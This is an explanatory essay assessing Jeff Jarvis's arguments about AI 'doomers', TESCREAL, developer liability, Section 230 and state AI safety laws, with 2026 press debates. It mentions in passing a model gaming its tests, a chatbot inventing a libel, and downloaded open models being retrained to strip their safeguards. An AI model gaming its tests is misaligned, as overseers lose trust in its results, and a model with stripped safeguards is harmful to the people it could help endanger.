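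The institute closed on April 16, 2024. According to its own closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The contract decision came after the email scandal, which may have hastened the closure. But the email could not have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email surfaced.

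The email and a passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper are both much better evidence for the eugenics charge than Amodei's donation. The paper lists "dysgenic pressures" among possible threats to humanity, by which Bostrom meant the more intellectually gifted having fewer children, though he thought genetic engineering would make the problem moot. These are reasons to distrust Bostrom on race and heredity, but they give little reason to distrust an effective altruist who buys mosquito nets or an engineer worried that a model is gaming its tests. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, two founders of modern statistics, were also eugenicists, and we still use their methods.

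Torres also argues that transhumanism is a more radical eugenics, since the old eugenicists wanted to perfect the species and transhumanists want to go beyond it. The aims do resemble each other. But the worst part of eugenics was coercion, and transhumanists generally say that people should choose enhancements for themselves. That promise is open to doubt, because whoever builds a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone.

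### What Yudkowsky proposed

Jarvis calls Yudkowsky doomerism's "primary prophet." Jarvis says Yudkowsky wants all AI stopped until people are ready for it, or else destroyed "with thermonuclear weapons so the remaining humans can learn their lesson," and calls this safety.

Yudkowsky made the proposal in *Time* in March 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with international agreements to keep the work from moving elsewhere. If a country outside the agreement started building a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training runs. The proposal is alarming, but it was for an airstrike that might provoke a nuclear war, and Jarvis misreported it as a nuclear attack.

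Jarvis may have been thinking of a since-deleted tweet in which Yudkowsky answered a question about how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He said that enough should survive to form a viable population. The answer is chilling, but it concerns how bad a war he would risk to avoid extinction, and he was not recommending the war as a lesson.

Brennan defends the proposal by pointing out that governments have weighed nuclear risk against other dangers since 1945, most recently when NATO countries helped Ukraine. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and Brennan reasonably asks how anyone would enforce one without some threat of force. But NATO was responding to a visible invasion, while an attack on a data center would respond to a forecast. The attack would be justified only if Yudkowsky is right about AI and other governments are confident that he is.

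### One name for opposite camps

Yudkowsky, doomerism's primary prophet, also doesn't fit Jarvis's definition of a doomer. Jarvis's doomers want to control the technology they warn about, but Yudkowsky wants nobody to have it, including the companies whose leaders Jarvis attacks.

Brennan makes a similar complaint about TESCREAL. Brennan thinks Torres too often treats anyone who holds one of the ideas as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Gebru and Torres apply the label both to Yudkowsky and to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believes that delaying AI will lead to the deaths of people it could have saved. Brennan accepts that the two men share assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan also accepts that a name for these assumptions helps a confused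 outsider, just as "liberal democracy" would help a medieval peasant who noticed how much Republicans and Democrats have in common.

Torres answers that nobody said the seven groups were identical. Torres defines a TESCREAList as someone who wants humanity to create or become a posthuman species, which excludes some effective altruists. Yudkowsky fits this definition because he wants superintelligence built once people know how to give it human values. Torres sees his disagreement with those who want it immediately as a small one between people who want nearly the same future. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, likewise call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both expect AI to be inevitable, powerful and ultimately beneficial.

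That description doesn't much help a legislator decide whether to allow the next training run, which one side wants to speed up and the other wants to ban. It may be a fair account of what the two sides hope for in a thousand years. The word "inevitable" also doesn't fit something that people are campaigning to stop.

### A shared history and a shared motive

Torres's historical claims are the best supported. Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the two best-known singularitarians, both took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky later founded Rationalism, which overlapped heavily with early effective altruism, and Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference that helped DeepMind's founders get money from Thiel. A history of how the AGI companies began would have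 to include these people.

In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) goes further, claiming that the AI companies were founded to realize a posthuman utopia, not for profit, and that every major company racing to build superintelligence came directly out of the movement. Torres adds that profit has become a significant motive since ChatGPT's release. This account of the companies' origins fits DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well, but not Meta and Alibaba, which were enormous businesses before they trained a large language model.

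Motives have to be shown person by person. Elon Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy," and Torres cites Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence. It is reasonable to take Musk at his word, but much less reasonable to infer what drives Amodei in 2026 from how he compared two charities in 2010. Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies.

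None of this makes AI's leaders a cult. A cult usually has a leader whom members obey, and it makes leaving hard. Jarvis offers no evidence of either among AI's leaders, who disagree about nearly everything that matters in the short run. Musk has sued OpenAI, and Yudkowsky would shut down all the AI companies. Some of these leaders do share an ideology, and Jarvis could make most of his criticisms using that word.

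### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Even if every AI executive were a devout longtermist, AI would be no more or less dangerous. A person's beliefs and interests are a good reason to check his claims against the evidence, and anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings on these grounds should discount his promises too.

Many of the people who warn about extinction don't fit the description. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who made modern AI possible, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and neither came to the subject through these movements. Bender and colleagues complain that warnings of an AI apocalypse now come from "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions," after the right-wing populist Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. They may be right that such people have fallen for a story that serves Big Tech, but longtermism would not be the reason.

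Torres also thinks the danger is real. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres warns that if the companies build a superintelligence that shares the TESCREAL worldview, humanity will probably go extinct.

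## What has he asked of lawmakers and journalists, and how have people responded?

Jarvis wants lawmakers to hold users, rather than the makers of AI models, responsible for most of the harm people do with AI. He wants journalists to stop trusting what AI's leaders say about it. He made his case to lawmakers mostly in 2023 and 2024, and his sharpest complaints about coverage of AI's leaders date from the fall of 2026.

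### Printers, booksellers and authors

Jarvis bases his view of liability on the history of print. "In the echo chamber," one of his *Posts about artificial intelligence*, recounts that printers were the first to be punished for what they printed, by burning, beheading or the loss of a hand. Booksellers later became responsible for what they sold, and finally authors for what they wrote. He thinks making AI developers liable for everything people could do with a model would be like blaming the printing press.

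Jarvis generally blames users, including those who tell a program to say something bad, but he allows for exceptions. At a World Economic Forum meeting on AI governance, some people wanted to put responsibility on the application, meaning the product a company builds around a model. Jarvis says that could be right in Michael Cohen's case, if Google misled Cohen by placing Bard next to its search engine.

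The history is less orderly than this. In 1579 an English executioner cut off the right hand of John Stubbs, who had written a pamphlet against Elizabeth I's plan to marry a French duke. The man who distributed it also lost a hand, but the queen pardoned the printer. Publishers also remained responsible after authors became responsible, and a newspaper that prints a libel is still liable for it along with the reporter. Booksellers in the United States gained some protection in *Smith v. California* (1959), when the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it. What people know and control explains these modern rules better than their place in the line from press to reader.

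Nobody chooses a chatbot's words the way an author chooses the words of a book. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. It would make no sense to blame the journalist, who neither asked for a falsehood nor published one. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer. Jarvis could cite that result as evidence that ordinary libel law already protects developers from unreasonable claims. It also suggests that they can manage without special immunity.

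### Section 230 and the Senate

Jarvis testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on January 10, 2024, at a hearing that touched on Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had introduced a bill to deny that shield to generative AI. Blumenthal remarked that no witness in his series of hearings on AI had disagreed with the idea, and Jarvis replied that he did. He worries that Congress will gradually cut away the law's protections, which he values because they let platforms both host and moderate public conversation.

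A senator then asked what should happen if a company such as Meta or Google misused AI to create false, defamatory content. Jarvis answered that the company would be the creator and therefore liable, like any other publication, according to Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024), a law firm's memo. This was a large concession, because it is close to the argument for the bill. Section 230 protects a platform from liability for information that another party provides, and a company whose chatbot writes a libel can't easily claim that another party provided it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law in the 1990s, said in 2023 that it does not cover generative AI.

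Jarvis's case is stronger where AI only processes what a user wrote. If a platform's software translates a libelous post into Spanish, the libel still came from the user, and a broad exception could make the platform liable for translating it. Congress could write an exception that covers answers that AI invents but not translations.

The debate over Section 230 has continued without Jarvis. Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026) describes senators of both parties criticizing the law at a Commerce Committee hearing in March. According to a statement on the committee's website, Section 230 should not cover what generative AI produces, and Congress erred in 1996 by deciding who would govern a new industry before deciding how. By the time the effects were clear, according to the statement, the industry was strong enough to resist correction. Jarvis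 thinks the law made public discourse online possible, so he and the critics disagree about whether AI policy should follow the precedent set for the internet.

### Was Congress an echo chamber?

After his hearing, Jarvis said that there is no greater echo chamber than Congress, where lobbyists and legislators agree with each other about laws they write and promote together. The witness list supports his claim. The other three witnesses in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) were the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast and the heads of trade groups for broadcasters and news publishers. All three favored making AI companies pay to license news content, as did Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, while Jarvis considered training on it fair use.

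Hawley had the opposite impression of the building. In his opening statement, he said that most of AI's enthusiasts were inside it, among the lobbyists, and that he had never met an unreserved supporter of AI in Missouri. The agreement Jarvis saw on the panel also did not extend to the whole Senate. Roll Call's *AI chatbots should pay for news, bipartisan Senate group says* (2024) notes that the Section 230 bill had already "hit a speed bump" when Hawley tried to pass it on the Senate floor. Ted Cruz had objected in December 2023, a month before Jarvis testified.

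### Open models and large incumbents

Jarvis fears regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He told the US Copyright Office that complicated legal requirements make it harder for new and open-source developers to compete, and he had the same worry when the European Union discussed restricting open-source models. He wants to counter the power of "already-huge" companies by making it easier for new competitors to enter the market.

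Jarvis offers Canada as a warning in his written statement, *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2024). Bill C-18 required Google and Facebook to negotiate with publishers over links to their news. Google agreed to pay about $75 million for an exemption, but Facebook's owner, Meta, took the links down. Jarvis says Facebook lost no traffic and publishers lost up to a third of theirs. This is a good example of a law hurting the people it was supposed to help, but it provides little evidence about how rules for testing AI would work.

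He is right about costs, because Google can easily afford a legal department that could use up a start-up's budget. But limits on open models do not always help incumbents, because some, such as Meta and Alibaba, have released open models themselves. Open release also carries a safety risk that he leaves out. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded, and those people can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

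Jarvis asks lawmakers to act on "rational proof of harms" rather than on moral panic. He calls this a Hippocratic oath for the internet: first, do no harm. Lawmakers need some standard of evidence, or they could restrict anything that someone finds frightening, but his is the wrong one for a harm that might kill millions, because the proof would come only after people had died. Medicine doesn't wait for proof of harm, since drug companies have to test a product before they sell it. For AI, lawmakers could require evidence of a dangerous ability, such as tests showing that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, without waiting for somebody to make one.

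### What the safety laws require

Two states have passed laws of roughly this kind, and California earlier attempted a stricter one. Jarvis takes no position on any of the three in his BuzzMachine posts on AI from 2023 to the first half of 2026. His general principles suggest he would be suspicious of such laws, but he might accept one that spared small developers.

The first bill, California's SB 1047, would have put obligations on the developers of the most powerful models and on the cloud companies that supply computing power to train them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. It would also have created a public computing cluster so that more people could take part in developing AI, the sort of openness Jarvis recommends. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side Of The Story*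 recounts the defeat from the supporters' side.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It places its heaviest duties on developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report on their risk assessments when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties.

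Jarvis's comparison with the printing press does not fit SB 53. The printers he describes suffered for other people's words, whereas SB 53 holds a developer responsible for its own conduct, such as hiding an incident or ignoring its own plan, and not for whatever a user types. A better comparison from the history of print would be the steam press, which needed a boiler. Boilers sometimes exploded, and requiring their makers to test them would not have restricted what anyone could print.

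Before release, only the developer can test a model or let someone else test it. A user cannot study how the company trained it, and an ordinary user has no safe way to check whether it would help with a biological weapon. Holding users liable also does little about the worst cases, because a terrorist will not worry about a lawsuit and could never pay for the damage. If a model does something dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it, there is no customer to blame.

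The obvious weakness of SB 53 is that developers write their own plans. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) warns that the people building AI may decide how they are governed, which he considers a more immediate danger than extinction. Jarvis's fear of capture is similar. It is a reason for lawmakers to set the tests themselves or give outsiders access, but a weak reason to move responsibility to users, which would suit the large companies very well.

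### A resignation and an email

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reports that 100 million people saw his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, known as alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. He added that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

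*The Wall Street Journal* profiled Coxon. According to the AI news site Implicator, Jarvis emailed the paper's reporters to tell them that rationalists and effective altruists are "part of a cult of eugenicists."

Some of the advice in that email is sensible. Readers should know if a source belongs to a movement with strong beliefs about the subject, just as they should know if he belongs to a union or a political party. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writes that practically everyone in the AI-safety community is also a Rationalist. But reporters could not have learned from an accusation against two whole movements whether Coxon was right about Anthropic. Hubinger's reply was a much better lead because he was in charge of the relevant research and had agreed in public that his employer lacked a plan. That was newsworthy regardless of his beliefs about heredity.

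Within about a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slowing the development of powerful models. Someone who shares Jarvis's suspicions could say that a leading company would benefit from a slowdown while it is ahead. That is possible, and reporters could investigate it by asking which slowdown Amodei would accept and whether it would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals.

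### Who won the midterms?

In November, Jarvis criticized *Politico* only for using in a headline the term "AI doomers," which he reserves for the leaders of AI companies. He did not object to the article's subheading, which credited "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" with uniting against the companies and their data centers.

He is right that the headline was misleading. A parent worried about chatbots or a farmer who doesn't want a data center next door doesn't necessarily think that AI will kill everyone. But some safety hawks do, and in ordinary English they are doomers. If journalists used the word only for executives, they would have no short name for people who fear extinction and want AI companies stopped.

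The post also aligns Jarvis with unfamiliar allies. He treats the winning coalition as the good side, though child-safety advocates include some of Section 230's fiercest critics. Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center was a witness at the Senate's March hearing on the law. Jarvis can join such advocates in opposing AI companies and still disagree with them about liability, but he will find it harder to dismiss their demands as the product of lobbying by publishers.

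His view of the press has shifted too. In 2023 he attributed hostile coverage of technology to commercial rivalry between publishers and technology companies. In 2026 he complained that coverage of AI is too credulous. Both complaints could be true of different articles, but commercial rivalry does not explain the credulous coverage.

### Replies to Jarvis

Few people have responded directly to what Jarvis writes about AI. Before the Senate hearing, his fellow witnesses politely told him that they disagreed with his written testimony. The Decoder's *Journalism professor Jeff Jarvis says we need to "rethink copyright"...* presents him as the dissenter on the panel. *Christianity Today*'s review of *The Web We Weave* engages more closely with his thinking, but it is about the internet.

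Jarvis did answer one objection. He had asked why AI shouldn't have the same right as journalists to read and learn, and some people pointed out that a program does not read, learn or have rights. Jarvis agreed and said he had been speaking metaphorically. He wrote that arguing instead that Google or Meta has a right to read and learn would have opened "a whole can of PR worms." The metaphor had made a claim on behalf of very large companies sound like one on behalf of readers, and his answer, though candid, concedes most of the objection.

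### Others who made the case, and one who made the opposite

Several writers made similar arguments in the fall of 2026, though not in reply to Jarvis. Torres's *The Media Is Failing Us* agrees with him about the ideology behind the companies but does not share his confidence that people will be able to shut the machines off.

The technology journalist Karl Bode is closer to Jarvis on extinction. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) argued that the press's fixation on doomsday hides the deadlier fact that regulators who should protect the public no longer function. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) added that doomsday talk exaggerates what AI companies' software can do and prepares the way for protectionist AI laws. He blames credulous coverage on media owners who would rather chase clicks than challenge the wealthy, which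 is a better explanation than Jarvis's theory of rivalry.

Bode is less persuasive about Coxon. He says Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, but Fortune's headline refers to three years at the lab. He also mocks Coxon for praising Donald Trump's dealmaking on Fox News and for agreeing with Trump that people had exaggerated the danger of global warming. Those remarks count against Coxon's judgment, but Hubinger had agreed with him about Anthropic, and Bode's criticism doesn't discredit Hubinger. Bode also describes the fear as a belief that software has become sentient, but a system without feelings would still be dangerous if it had a harmful goal and the ability to pursue it.

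Karpf, a political scientist, disagrees with people who consider the warnings mere marketing. He thinks the insiders believe what they say, but that their belief is no reason for anyone else to agree. This is a more careful version of Jarvis's criticism, because reporters can make it without proving bad faith.

The movement also has opponents on the right. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Jarvis also warns of regulatory capture, but Sacks was a venture capitalist in an administration that wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Bode, by contrast, wants effective regulators, so critics who agree that AI companies exploit fear still disagree about what the law should be.

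The historian Rutger Bregman reached the opposite conclusion after years of agreeing with the skeptics. In 2024 he laughed along when ChatGPT couldn't count the r's in "strawberry." In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says that people who called AI a hoax or a bubble kept being wrong, while the people who sounded insane kept being right for ten years.

Like Jarvis, Bregman argues from a track record, but he has chosen a more relevant one, since past forecasts about AI are better evidence about AI than old fears about comic books are. The forecasts that came true were mostly about how capable AI would become, so he still has to show why they support the forecast of catastrophe. People who correctly predicted AI's rapid progress could still be wrong about catastrophe, although that progress is a good reason to check whether AI is safe.
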